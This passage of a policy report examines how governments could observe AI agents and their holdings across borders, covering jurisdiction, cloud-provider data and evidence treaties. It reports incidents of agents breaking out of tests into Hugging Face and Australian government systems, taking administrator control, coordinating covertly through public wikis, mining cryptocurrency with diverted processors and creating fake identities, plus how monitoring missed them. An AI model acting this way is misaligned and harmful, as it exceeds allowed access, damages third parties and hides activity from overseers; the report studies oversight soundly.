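# Observing AI agents and what they hold across national borders

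## What would it mean to observe an AI agent and what it holds?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts or payments, with little human approval of each step. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent restocking a warehouse may query a database, write to suppliers, compare their offers and pay an invoice before anyone checks its work. Because an agent is software, it can run on servers in one country, spend from an account in another and act in the name of a company registered in a third. The practical question for any one government is what it can find out about the whole agent, from whom, and how quickly.

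Definitions of "agent" vary. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) emphasizes that the language model inside the agent determines, while running, which actions to take, in what order and how many. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore take different paths, so an outside observer needs a record of the run, not just the agent's instructions, to learn what it did. Counting agents requires a more mechanical test. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed 30 widely used products and included only systems that can work with minimal oversight, pursue a high-level goal (in practice, at least three uses of a tool without step-by-step instructions), change things outside the conversation, and handle loosely specified tasks.

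### A purchasing agent and the people around it

Suppose a furniture maker in France uses an agent to buy timber and fittings. An American company is the developer, the organisation that trained the model the agent runs on. The furniture maker is the operator, the person or organisation that sets an agent running and can normally stop it, though Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents they studied. The agent runs in a cloud region in Japan. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one place where a cloud customer chooses to run software.

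The agent's resource holdings are the computing capacity, money, accounts and legal claims that it can use or direct, whoever owns them. Here they are some prepaid computing time, a company card with a monthly limit, logins at forty suppliers, the right to a load of oak that the firm has already paid for, and a small wallet of stablecoins (crypto-assets designed to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar) for a supplier who prefers them. The furniture maker owns all of it. Little of this is unusual. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several products that let agents make purchases over existing payment networks or from ordinary bank accounts.

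In practice, another company often sits between the developer and the operator. HubSpot, an American software firm, sells business customers a kit for configuring their own agents, using models from OpenAI. According to Staufer and colleagues, the platform cannot anticipate everything its customers will do with the kit, and the customers cannot inspect how the model behaves. An official who asks either of them about the agent will therefore get only a partial account.

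### What an authority would want to know

Four facts would let an authority say that it can see an agent:

- That the agent exists. To a supplier, an order from the furniture maker's agent may look exactly like an order from a clerk. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, 21 of the 30 agents had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and only seven published stable technical identifiers by which a website could recognise them.
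- Who controls it, which means both the operator and anyone else able to change its instructions or switch it off.
- What it holds. No single statement of account covers this. The cloud provider knows the computing bill, the card issuer knows the card, and each supplier knows its own contract.
- What it does. The best evidence is the log of the agent's steps, and its quality varies: 12 of the 30 agents offered their users no monitoring of usage, or only a notice on reaching a limit.

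The second fact depends on attribution, which means linking an action, account or wallet to a particular agent and to a person answerable for it. Either link can fail without the other. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call the link to a human "thin" identity and compare it to the checks banks use to establish who their customers are. "Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another, which is harder because agents can copy themselves, merge and vanish. Thin identity is mostly enough for an authority that only wants somebody to question. Adding up holdings takes more, because if an agent makes five copies of itself and each has a wallet, somebody has to decide whether that is one holder or five.

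A name doesn't answer every legal question about an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) uses "legal attribution gap" for a longer list of questions that a court may ask about each of an agent's acts: which legal person it acted for, whether that person had authority for this particular act, whether they had the legal capacity to perform it, and whether anyone can enforce what follows. Its main criticism is that existing legal processes can answer these questions only slowly, and an agent may perform thousands of acts in the meantime.

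A blind spot is a fact about an agent that an authority needs and cannot obtain in time, because the record is missing, is held abroad or does not identify anyone. The purchasing agent can illustrate all three. A record would be missing if nobody noted that the agent, rather than an employee, placed a disputed order. The cloud provider's technical logs are in Japan, where a French official has no power to collect them. The stablecoin payment is on a public blockchain, where anyone can read the amount and the addresses. But an address is a string of characters derived from a cryptographic key, and as Marino and Juels point out, it is often hard to tell from the activity whether a person or an agent is using it.

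The remedies for these problems have almost nothing in common. If no record exists, even a generous treaty on evidence won't help, and someone must be required to keep one. If the record is held abroad, there must be a channel for requesting it. If the record names nobody, some business must be required to identify its customers. Missing records may be the largest of these problems at present, at least where agents use crypto. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), a review from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, concludes that the data needed to assess these developments "barely exists".

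### Known firms, missing operators and unintended acts

How much trouble a blind spot causes depends on who stands behind the agent.

Most of the time a known firm does, as with the furniture maker. Regulators can then hold the firm responsible under existing rules, as Wu notes, and some governments have spelled this out. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI, which *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes as the first national one of its kind, keeps organisations legally accountable for what their agents do. The authority can write to the firm and ask, as it would in other cases, but the firm may not know the answer. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners in security, open-source intelligence and AI safety. They concluded that as agents prove useful, operators check their output less critically and lose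 track of what the agents have done.

Sometimes an agent's operator is anonymous or has walked away. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) expects this to become common. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind decentralised networks or shell companies (companies with no substantial business of their own). Such an agent need not be criminal; one example in the paper is an agent that people have come to trust for settling disputes and that outlives its owner. The paper favours letting courts sanction the agent itself, much as maritime law lets a claimant proceed against a ship when the shipowner is far away. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) argues that even when an "Orphan" AI's link to its maker has broken, a rule of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) could still assign the agent's acts to that maker. The two positions are closer than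 they look, because strict liability settles who ought to pay but is worth little until somebody finds them. The prediction that ownerless agents will become common rests on reasoning about incentives and accidents, and nobody has a count of them.

An agent acting outside its developer's control poses another problem, which can arise even when everyone knows whose agent it is. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian health-statistics portal through actions the company said it did not intend, and that the government heard nothing from OpenAI until September. Asking the firm what its agent was for would have produced an honest answer that didn't help the government. The authority needs quick notice and some evidence that doesn't come from the firm. There is dispute over when the phrase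 "loss of control" applies. The International AI Safety Report reserves it for systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, while Bollinger and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, ranging from a chatbot that slips past a safeguard to a system that resists shutdown while acquiring resources worldwide. On either view, a known firm's agent can go out of control overnight without any change to company registers.

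### Why holdings are worth watching

People who worry about AI systems gaining power have a particular reason to care about holdings. Money and computing capacity help with nearly any goal, so a capable agent with a long-term goal has a reason to gather them, even if nobody told it to and even if the goal is harmless. Marino and Juels make this point about crypto-assets, and mention that researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found an agent under development mining cryptocurrency without any human instruction. Arbel and colleagues write that "an AI with no compute cannot even run," and call this the resource constraint thesis. Somebody has to supply the computing capacity, and usually somebody has to pay for it. An agent that was extending its reach would therefore probably have to increase its holdings first, and the increase would show up in the books of a cloud provider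 or a payment firm. This is also true of a self-funding agent, one that earns enough to cover its own computing bill.

One practical reason to observe what an agent holds is that officials cannot read its aims from outside, whereas invoices already exist for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Bollinger and colleagues point out that the most capable agents' reasoning has to pass through a small number of cloud providers, and they see a supporting role for financial intelligence, such as odd bills and unusual purchases of computing capacity. They add that most companies able to see such traces are not looking for AI risks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) goes further and proposes continuous monitoring of agents' transactions, their use of computing resources and the concentration of power among them.

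Growth in an AI agent's holdings does not by itself show that the agent is seeking power. AI systems lack legal personhood (Arbel and colleagues would change that in part, by giving agents a corporate form with human owners), so nearly everything an agent holds today legally belongs to a person or a firm. When the holdings grow, the usual explanation is that the owner decided to spend more. The furniture maker's agent might triple its purchases before a busy season and open accounts with ten new suppliers just to meet demand for chairs. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in AI models, defines it as acquiring resources, evading oversight or resisting termination "beyond what is necessary for the assigned tasks". An observer who sees only an agent's balance, and not its task, cannot apply this definition. Nobody has shown that the warning signs work, either. Bollinger and colleagues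 wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their frameworks against real incidents of loss of control because nobody had confirmed one.

The reply seems right as far as it goes, and it rules out any simple alarm triggered when an agent's holdings pass a certain sum. (*Distributional AGI Safety* objects to fixed thresholds for a different reason, that advanced agents would adapt to them.) The reply is a weaker argument against knowing the holdings at all. A balance becomes informative alongside the other three facts, for instance when it is larger than any task the operator can name would require, or when no owner claims it. Holdings also give an authority something to act on, since it cannot imprison an agent but may be able to freeze an account or have a provider cut off the computing capacity.

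### When a state can demand an answer

An authority can demand the four facts only if it has jurisdiction, the legal power to do so. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the power to make rules from the power to enforce them. A state may make rules that reach conduct abroad if it can show some connection to that conduct. Enforcing them abroad is much more restricted. Since the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in a dispute between France and Turkey, the starting point has been that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory unless some rule permits it, which in practice usually means the other state must consent. That leaves an authority three bases for seeking information about an agent.

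Territory is the most solid basis. French officials can order people in France to hand over what they have. Eurojust's *Production orders under Article 18 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2024) explains that, under Article 18 of this cybercrime treaty, this covers computer data in a person's "possession or control". The furniture maker could therefore have to produce logs that it controls from France, although the machines are in Japan. Territory is harder to apply to the machines themselves. Van Benthem and colleagues note that cloud systems can split one piece of processing among servers in several countries, so regulators struggle to say where it took place.

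A state can also give orders to people and firms that are subject to its law but are located, or keep their servers, elsewhere. These have traditionally been its own citizens and companies, but they increasingly include foreign firms that serve its residents. Article 18 lets authorities order a service provider to hand over subscriber information if it offers services in their territory. The provider need not be located there, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee, which issues guidance on the treaty. The draft text of the UN cybercrime convention on the Cyber Policy Portal contains the same pair of powers. These orders help with only some of the four facts. Subscriber information identifies the customer behind an account, so it can help show who controls an agent but not what the agent did.

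For the rest, a state depends on agreements with other states, chiefly mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it. Investigators may not simply collect the evidence themselves. According to teaching material from UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, unauthorised access to systems in another country can violate that country's sovereignty even when the purpose is to trace an attack. There is little groundwork yet for agents in particular. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of agent identity in China, finds that an identity verified there does not carry over to Europe's system, and that no agreement on mutual recognition exists.

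All three bases assume that the authority knows of a place, a person, or at least a state to write to. It may know none of these when an agent has an anonymous operator and runs on unknown servers. Financial intelligence units (FIUs) have long experience of working from incomplete information like this. An FIU is the national body that receives reports of suspicious transactions from banks and other businesses, analyses them and passes on the results. Copying FIUs for AI agents is appealing because those in different countries already exchange what they find.

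## Who noticed when AI agents acted in other countries, and who had to be told?

Authorities can share information about an incident only after somebody has noticed it. Most of the evidence about who notices an AI agent acting across a border, and how soon, comes from the middle of 2026 and concerns OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. While OpenAI was training or testing its agents, they got into Australian government websites, another company's servers and some public wikis. These incidents should have been relatively easy to notice, because OpenAI was both developer and operator and kept all the logs.

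### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where Services Australia, a government agency, publishes figures on the national health insurance scheme. According to a later OpenAI statement reported by IT-Online, the company had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent had trouble getting the figure and found a way around the portal's restrictions. It then ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

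Australia learned of this from OpenAI, which had itself found out late. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, during a review of old training and test runs that it had begun after a different incident in July. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Nobody appears to have known for the first 54 of those days, and OpenAI knew for the remaining 30 before it told the Australian government.

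The email ran to five paragraphs, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI agent hacks another Australian government system*, and went to a public mailbox that security researchers normally use to report weaknesses in the agency's systems. On 15 September Services Australia passed the matter to the Australian Signals Directorate, the national agency for signals intelligence and cyber security. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public the following week, and complained about both the delay and the choice of mailbox. News that a foreign company's agent has been inside a government server is probably too urgent for a mailbox whose reports can usually wait. Somebody at OpenAI may have chosen it because the agent had found a weakness in the portal. Banks don't have to work out where to report suspicions about a customer, because the law requires them to tell the financial intelligence unit.

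OpenAI apologised on 29 September. It explained the 30-day delay by saying that it had wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Wanting to get the facts straight first is reasonable, but Services Australia lost a month in which it could have examined its own server. OpenAI now seems to accept this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

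### What counts as an intrusion

The same review identified three more Australian bodies, though it is less clear whether they had anything to report. IT-Online gives OpenAI's description of each. At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model queried a public mapping tool and got back configuration details, job logs and website metadata. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the Victorian agency's access policies.

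The third body was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI decided that the activity there fell below its threshold for disclosure, and Smalley and Greig quote it as saying that the activity "seemed consistent with public access". The downloaded material does appear to have been public, but OpenAI also says its agents tried and failed to get past the institute's access controls. Cybernews cites an Australian Broadcasting Corporation report that hundreds of agents tried different tactics for almost a week.

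In these cases, establishing whether an agent went somewhere it shouldn't have takes information from both OpenAI, which can tell which requests came from its agents, and the agency, which can tell which of its files it meant the public to see. If OpenAI alone decides what to report, the agency won't hear about some cases it would have counted.

A fifth case came to light within days of the apology. An OpenAI agent had collected fire statistics that the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service did not publish. OpenAI became aware of it on 29 September, reviewed it and told the Signals Directorate on 1 October. It had taken two days to report the case, down from 30, presumably because of the public row. State officials believe the access took place in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*. That would mean at least 91 days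 passed before anyone noticed, longer than for the Medicare portal. Embarrassment can make a company report faster, but noticing sooner requires better monitoring. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and paged its staff.

OpenAI told the inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, so more cases may follow. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the same hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Anthropic's finding may well be right, but an Australian official could check it only against the agencies' own server logs, and no one had found OpenAI's agents through those logs.

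The delays elsewhere vary a good deal, mostly because different people were watching.

| Case | Where the agent ran | Where the effects fell | Who noticed first | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June 2026 | OpenAI's research systems | Australia | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days to notice, 84 to tell the agency |
| New South Wales parks service, June 2026 | OpenAI's research systems | Australia | OpenAI, in a later review | At least 91 days to notice, two more to tell the government |
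| Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI's research systems | An American company | Hugging Face | At most 5 days to notice, 9 to link the agents to OpenAI |
| German wiki, from 24 May 2026 | OpenAI's research systems | A German-language website | A moderator, who removed the posts as spam | 9 days to notice, 103 until researchers published |
| Library and Archives Canada, from 28 May 2026 | Unknown | Canada | Transluce, an American research lab | 123 days to tell the Canadian government |
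| Alibaba's ROME, 2025 | A Chinese lab's training servers | The lab's own computing capacity and an outside computer | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | Not dated |

### Two investigations of one intrusion

In July 2026, agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because the answers to the test might be there. Both companies are American, so nobody had to find out about the break-in from another country. But it is the best documented of the cases, and it shows how two organisations discovered that they were investigating the same incident.

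Hugging Face noticed the agents first. They were in its production systems from 11 to 13 July, and its security team detected and stopped them, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public notice. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that the agents were its own when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

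The rest of the timeline comes from OpenAI's August technical report. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. The next day staff went through files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on an outside service, found credentials for Hugging Face, and contacted the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said that its own inquiry had also turned up the outside account and one of OpenAI's server names. OpenAI publicly disclosed its part on 21 July.

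The credentials, the server name and the outside account were shared identifiers, which are data items that appear in two sets of records and allow them to be matched. Each company had held half of the explanation for days, and once they compared what they knew, attribution took less than a day. This was partly luck, because the credentials pointed to an obvious company to call, and Hugging Face had kept good records and was willing to discuss them. An investigator who finds an unfamiliar wallet address in a log would not know whom to call.

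OpenAI's own staff also noticed the agents' behaviour in stages. According to the technical report, an internal team saw agents using unapproved message boards and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They took the service offline, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to act earlier. An outside authority receiving the same alerts would have had less context than the people who misjudged them, which is a reason for some caution about schemes that would simply forward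 companies' alerts to a regulator.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their finding that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used the unapproved message board between 7 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), though earlier accounts had suggested one or two. A victim's logs may therefore be a poor guide to how many agents took part.

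The outside investigators could examine only dates that OpenAI chose, and OpenAI's own investigation process was out of scope (METR, 2026). So there is independent evidence of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of who inside the company noticed what, and when. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth around $400,000.

### Public traces that name nobody

Sometimes an agent's actions are recorded in public and the record still doesn't help much. On 24 May 2026, agents began leaving links and answers for one another on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). A human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam, which was a sensible reading of strange links on an old wiki. In the week from 16 June, the agents made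 about 13,000 edits. The last edits came on 1 and 2 July.

Four researchers who had been searching for AI agents on the open internet published the story on 4 September. OpenAI has since acknowledged the case, but it is disputed whether it would have done so unprompted. Willison quotes a Reuters report in which unnamed people allege that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet, and that some colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted a wider inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation.

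Other people then searched for similar traces. Volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives another count, and a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI gave The Express Tribune (2026) a figure of 18. These counts can't be added together because different people were looking at some of the same sites. Axios also cautions that much of the volunteers' work hasn't been independently confirmed.

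The volunteers could read the agents' posts, but for most of the new sites they could not tell which company was running the agents. They matched usernames and repeated strings of data across sites, and The Express Tribune reports that investigators traced some activity to internet addresses associated with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Such an address identifies the cloud provider, which presumably knows which customer was using it but has no reason to tell a volunteer.

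On 28 May and 9 June, AI agents sent a series of requests to the search service of Library and Archives Canada. A public web archive in Portugal happened to capture 899 of them. Transluce, a research lab in San Francisco, found them there and told the Canadian government on 28 September, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian govt website*. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) adds that the queries concerned divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and that 13 of the 899 contained attempts to exploit weaknesses in the search function. The attempts seem to have failed, and Canada's cyber security centre saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems.

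Here the target was in Canada, the record was in Portugal, and the people who understood the record were in the United States, though nobody had arranged this. Transluce said the tactics resembled activity from the same period that it had attributed to OpenAI, but it declined to attribute these attempts with confidence. That caution seems right, since two developers' agents might well behave alike if given similar research questions. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had given Canadian officials an initial briefing. Canada could at least ask a likely company about the 899 requests, which would not have been possible if the tactics had resembled no known developer's.

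### A cloud firewall and a government tester

Two other cases came to light through organisations that were already in a position to watch. One is the Alibaba mining incident that Marino and Juels mention, which involved an agent called ROME. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers of the lab that built ROME, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The lab's researchers had not detected the behaviour from the training process. The agent had diverted graphics processors meant for its training and opened a connection to a computer outside the cloud. Live Science does not identify the country where that computer was located.

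This gives modest support to the hope that a cloud provider's ordinary records would show an agent extending its holdings. The signs the provider noticed included the use of computing capacity for a purpose that nobody had assigned. But the lab and the provider had ties to the same corporate group, so the alert could reach the lab easily and both sides had good reason to take it seriously. A provider that sees the same pattern from a paying customer in another country may conclude that the customer is mining cryptocurrency, which is usually the correct explanation.

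The other case is the only one here in which a government body appears to have been among the first to know. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates leading models before their release. By AInauten's summary, the institute reported that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had directed sustained and potentially harmful activity at real people and organisations. Apparently in the same tests, one agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems, according to Cai's August report for Reuters, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. The institute had an advantage over Services Australia and the Canadian archive because it was already observing the agents. Few governments have such a body, and it can observe a model only in the tests it runs.

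A government may not learn what it needs to know from even a prompt and honest disclosure. In July Anthropic revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations. Smalley and Greig note that it had not named them by late September, so an official reading the announcement could not tell whether any of them was in their country.

### Who had to be told

Perhaps nobody, in most of these cases. The fullest comparison of the rules is Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. They find that no federal law in the United States clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test and into somebody's systems. What exists is a handful of state laws, which differ mainly in their deadlines:

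- California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.
- New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027. They shorten the period to 72 hours and define a reportable incident in essentially the same way.

That shared definition is narrow, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met it. The agent in the Medicare portal retrieved aggregate statistics and internal files, and the parks service lost control of some figures about fires. Nobody was hurt or in danger in either case.

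The European Union's rule is broader on paper. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models, without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion. As Fischer and Presta explain, the Act's definition covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the intrusion arguably involved none of these. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Many of the cases above could become reportable in Europe if the AI Office's view holds, but otherwise Article 55 will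 have much the same gap as the American laws.

These laws share a difficulty because lawmakers tied the duty to report to harm. Their choice is understandable, since a duty to report every request that went beyond an agent's instructions would overwhelm the recipient. The Institute of Health and Welfare alone seems to have attracted hundreds of agents. But an authority trying to observe agents needs to know when one did something its operator did not intend in a place where it had no legitimate reason to be, even if it did no damage, because damage is partly a matter of chance.

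Criminal law doesn't fill the gap either. The main American statute on computer intrusion requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta argue that when an AI system acts by itself, it is unclear who had that intention. In Australia, ministers have asked a task force to examine whether OpenAI broke the law and whether existing law is adequate.

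Even if the definitions covered these incidents, the reporting deadlines would not speed up detection, because the clock starts at discovery. OpenAI took 54 days to learn of the Medicare access, and the recipient was told on day 84. A 15-day limit would have required notice by day 69 (26 August), and a 72-hour limit by day 57 (14 August), 27 days sooner than it came. Notice in the parks service case would have met a 72-hour limit despite coming more than three months after the event. A deadline could even slightly reward slow detection, since a company that never reviews its old logs never starts the clock. Addressing slow detection would require a separate duty to monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have promised controls and audits in a White House accord, but those are voluntary.

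Article 55 sends the report to the AI Office. The American duties come from state law, and Fischer and Presta describe nothing in them that entitles the government of the country where the agent acted to a report, though ruling out such a duty would take a close reading of each statute. On the available evidence, the result is rather strange. The EU received a report about one American company's agents breaking into another American company, presumably because OpenAI offers its models in Europe, while Australia, whose own servers the agent had entered, depended on being told as a courtesy. The EU's duty applies to developers that sell in its market, and it doesn't provide reports to countries without such a law, even when the effects occur there. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting in Australia and other countries.

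All of these duties also fall on developers. That made no difference in the OpenAI incidents, because the developer was running the agents. If the French furniture maker's purchasing agent wandered into a Canadian archive, the furniture maker or its cloud provider would have the logs, and the American developer might have no evidence to discover. The furniture maker would have no duty under any of the four laws, because it has never developed a model.

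### Borrowed accounts and short stays

The incidents are better evidence of what agents do than of what they hold. ROME used processors that belonged to its makers. At Hugging Face, the agents temporarily held resources in the ordinary sense, since they could use other people's credentials, a stranger's storage account from 9 to 13 July, and computing capacity in a cloud customer's workspace. None of these cases shows an agent keeping money, accounts or computing capacity in another country for long. They are therefore weak evidence about how soon anyone would notice one that did, especially since money sitting in a foreign account would be less noticeable than 13,000 edits to a wiki.

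The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, for two reasons. First, the table includes only cases that somebody eventually noticed, so the slowest are missing. This is also partly why OpenAI is so prominent. It went back through its old runs after July and found the Australian cases, whereas a company that had not looked would have nothing to disclose. Second, in nearly all the cases investigators had a developer to ask, or at least a likely one. When the volunteers had no company to approach, as with most of the small websites they found, they could get only the text of the messages and in some cases an internet address. The next person who could tell them more was somebody at a cloud provider.

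## What can a government learn about an agent running on foreign servers?

A cloud provider usually knows who pays for a server and how heavily they use it, but not what they use it for. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how computing providers could help to regulate AI, lists the data providers collect, based on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers. They hold customers' names, email addresses, telephone numbers, card or bank details, tax numbers and sometimes an identity document. They also log the internet addresses, devices and time zones from which people sign in. They record which hardware each customer ordered and for how many hours for billing, and measure electricity use and network traffic to keep their data centres running.

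The billing data come from the provider's own meters, so customers would find them very hard to falsify, but much of the identity information is whatever customers typed in. An official could learn that somebody rented four processors in Tokyo for 900 hours and still have only an unchecked name for that customer.

Providers normally design their services so that they can't inspect or keep a customer's code and data. The study concludes that providers could probably tell from the hardware whether a very large job is training a model or running one. They can't currently tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

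The furniture maker's purchasing agent might not look like AI to the company running the servers in Japan. The program that tracks orders and contacts suppliers can run on a cheap, ordinary server, while the model runs on the AI developer's machines and receives a request whenever the program needs a decision. The provider would see what looks like any small business application exchanging encrypted traffic with a few outside addresses. One of those addresses might belong to an AI developer, but a shop with a chatbot on its website makes the same connection. The provider can therefore help show who controls the agent and part of what it holds, but little of what it does, unless the agent sets off a security alarm, as Alibaba's ROME did.

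### The firms in between

The developer sees much of what the cloud provider can't. Agents usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The company running the API receives the agent's instructions and produces the replies, so it has something close to a log of the agent's reasoning for as long as it keeps those records. But its customer may be a software firm such as HubSpot, in which case only that firm knows about the furniture maker.

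Extra firms can be involved on the hardware side too. Wu describes former Bitcoin miners that now rent out their buildings and electricity connections, or run AI processors for other companies. One of them, IREN, operates processors for Microsoft, which has cloud customers of its own. A company like this could tell a visiting inspector who its tenant was and how much it paid for electricity, but it would probably know nothing about agents.

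An official starting from an internet address might therefore have to ask the cloud provider, then a reseller, then a software firm, and finally the furniture maker, because each firm can identify only its own customer. If the firms are in different countries, the official may need a new legal procedure at every step.

### Asking for a record held abroad

There are five main routes, at very different stages of readiness.

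| Route | What it allows | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | One state asks another to obtain evidence | Usually none; about 10 months on average, by a European Commission estimate of 2018 | In long use |
| US CLOUD Act (2018) | US authorities can demand data that providers under US jurisdiction control, wherever it is; partner states can send orders directly to American providers | None fixed in the Act | Agreements with Britain in force since October 2022 and with Australia since January 2024 |
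| EU e-Evidence Regulation (2023) | An authority in one member state orders a provider in another to produce data | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Date of application 18 August 2026 |
| Second protocol to the Budapest Convention | Investigators ask a foreign provider directly for subscriber information, or have its government enforce their order | 30 days for a direct request; for an enforced order, 45 days to serve it, then 20 for subscriber information or 45 for traffic data | Open for signature since May 2022; needs five ratifications, of which it had two by the end of 2023 |
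| UN cybercrime convention | States assist each other and keep contact points open around the clock | None fixed for ordinary requests | Open for signature since October 2025; takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification |

At 10 months a request, tracing an agent through three firms in three countries would take two and a half years.

The e-Evidence Regulation is the biggest improvement for a French prosecutor. It applies to providers that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data, so it would cover an agent's server in Japan if the cloud company also sells to Europeans. When the cloud customer is a business, the prosecutor must normally send an order for data to that business, and may go to the cloud provider only if nobody can identify the business or if approaching it could harm the investigation. That exception should cover an agent whose operator is anonymous. Prosecutors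 can seek subscriber information for any crime, but most traffic records and stored content only for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years or for some listed offences.

Australia could not have used its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States to obtain OpenAI's own records after the company's agent entered the Medicare portal. The Act forbids partner governments to use these agreements to target a "United States person", which includes companies incorporated in the United States, such as OpenAI. Australia would have had to use mutual legal assistance or rely on the company's cooperation.

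All five routes serve criminal cases. An order under a CLOUD Act agreement must concern serious crime and identify a particular person, account, address or device. The second protocol covers specific criminal investigations, and the UN convention's wider provisions on sharing evidence apply to crimes with a maximum sentence of four years or more. Routine monitoring has no suspect, so an authority that wanted to know how many agents are running in a cloud region, or whether one agent's computing capacity has doubled since the spring, could not name a crime or an account. Without these limits, any government could trawl through foreigners' files, and loosening the limits to monitor agents would expose many people who have never used one.

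Some financial supervisors can already question cloud companies without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. Wu notes that in late 2025 supervisors designated 19 technology firms, including cloud providers, as critical under DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of finance. Supervisors can inspect these firms and demand documents from them. They want to know whether banks could survive an outage, so they have no reason to ask which customers run agents. But DORA shows that governments can set up routine access to cloud companies when they care enough about the risk.

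### Making providers identify their customers

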